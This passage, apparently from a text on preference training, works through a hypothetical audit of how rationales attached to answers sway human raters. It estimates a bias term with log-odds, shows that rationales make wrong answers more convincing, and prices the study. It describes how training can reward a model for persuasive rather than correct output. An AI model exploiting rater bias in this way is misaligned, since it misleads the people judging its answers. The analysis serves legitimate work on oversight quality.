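| | Wrong answer without rationale | Wrong answer with rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer without rationale | 70% | 58% |
| Right answer with rationale | 76% | 65% |

To estimate the cue's pull, the developer converts each percentage *p* into log-odds, *L* = ln(*p* ÷ (1 - *p*)), and compares the two cells in which only one answer has a rationale:

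*b* = (*L* when only the right answer has one - *L* when only the wrong answer has one) ÷ 2 = (1.15 - 0.32) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.41

The difference in quality between the answers is the same in both cells, so it cancels out. The developer divides by two because moving the rationale from the wrong answer to the right one takes the advantage from one and gives it to the other. This *b* is the bias term in the formula for a rater's choice. At *b* = 0.41, raters would choose the answer with the rationale about 60% of the time if the two were otherwise equal. With a penalty of β = 0.1, training could then raise the share of answers with a rationale from 10% to about 87%.

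The other two cells show whether rationales help raters tell right answers from wrong ones. If raters merely liked rationales, that preference would cancel out when both answers had one, and raters would choose the right answer 70% of the time in both cells. Here they choose it only 65% of the time when both answers have rationales, so the rationales have made wrong answers more convincing relative to right ones, as they did in the ratings collected by Palta and colleagues.

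To decide whether to hide rationales, the developer also needs to know how often its model writes them. Suppose it gives one with 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. If the two answers in a pair are independent, both have a rationale in 72% of pairs, only the right one in 18%, only the wrong one in 8%, and neither in 2%. The expected accuracy of the labels is

0.72 × 65% + 0.18 × 76% + 0.08 × 58% + 0.02 × 70% ≈ 66.5%

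Hiding every rationale would raise this to 70%. Nearly all the gain would come from pairs in which both answers have a rationale. In the remaining pairs, the rationale leads raters to the right answer about as often as it misleads them.

If the model instead gave a rationale with 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, the same raters, with the same *b*, would label about 72% of pairs correctly. Hiding the rationales would then make the labels slightly worse.

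The developer should run the audit with two questions: which answer is more likely to be correct, and which one the rater would rather receive. If the rationale affects only responses to the second question, raters may simply like explanations. A separate group of raters should answer each question, because people find it hard to keep such judgements apart.

With 1,000 labels in each cell, the standard error is about 0.05 for *b* and about 0.1 for the difference between the "both" and "neither" cells. The real uncertainty would be somewhat larger, because labels from the same rater or about the same question are not fully independent. At the prices Lambert gives, 4,000 labels would cost from $4,000 to $40,000 or more, plus the specialists' time.

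The same design can test a remedy, such as requiring raters to record a judgement before they see any rationale. The developer would run the audit with and without the remedy. A successful remedy would reduce *b* and bring the "both" cell closer to 70%, without making raters less accurate when neither answer has a rationale.
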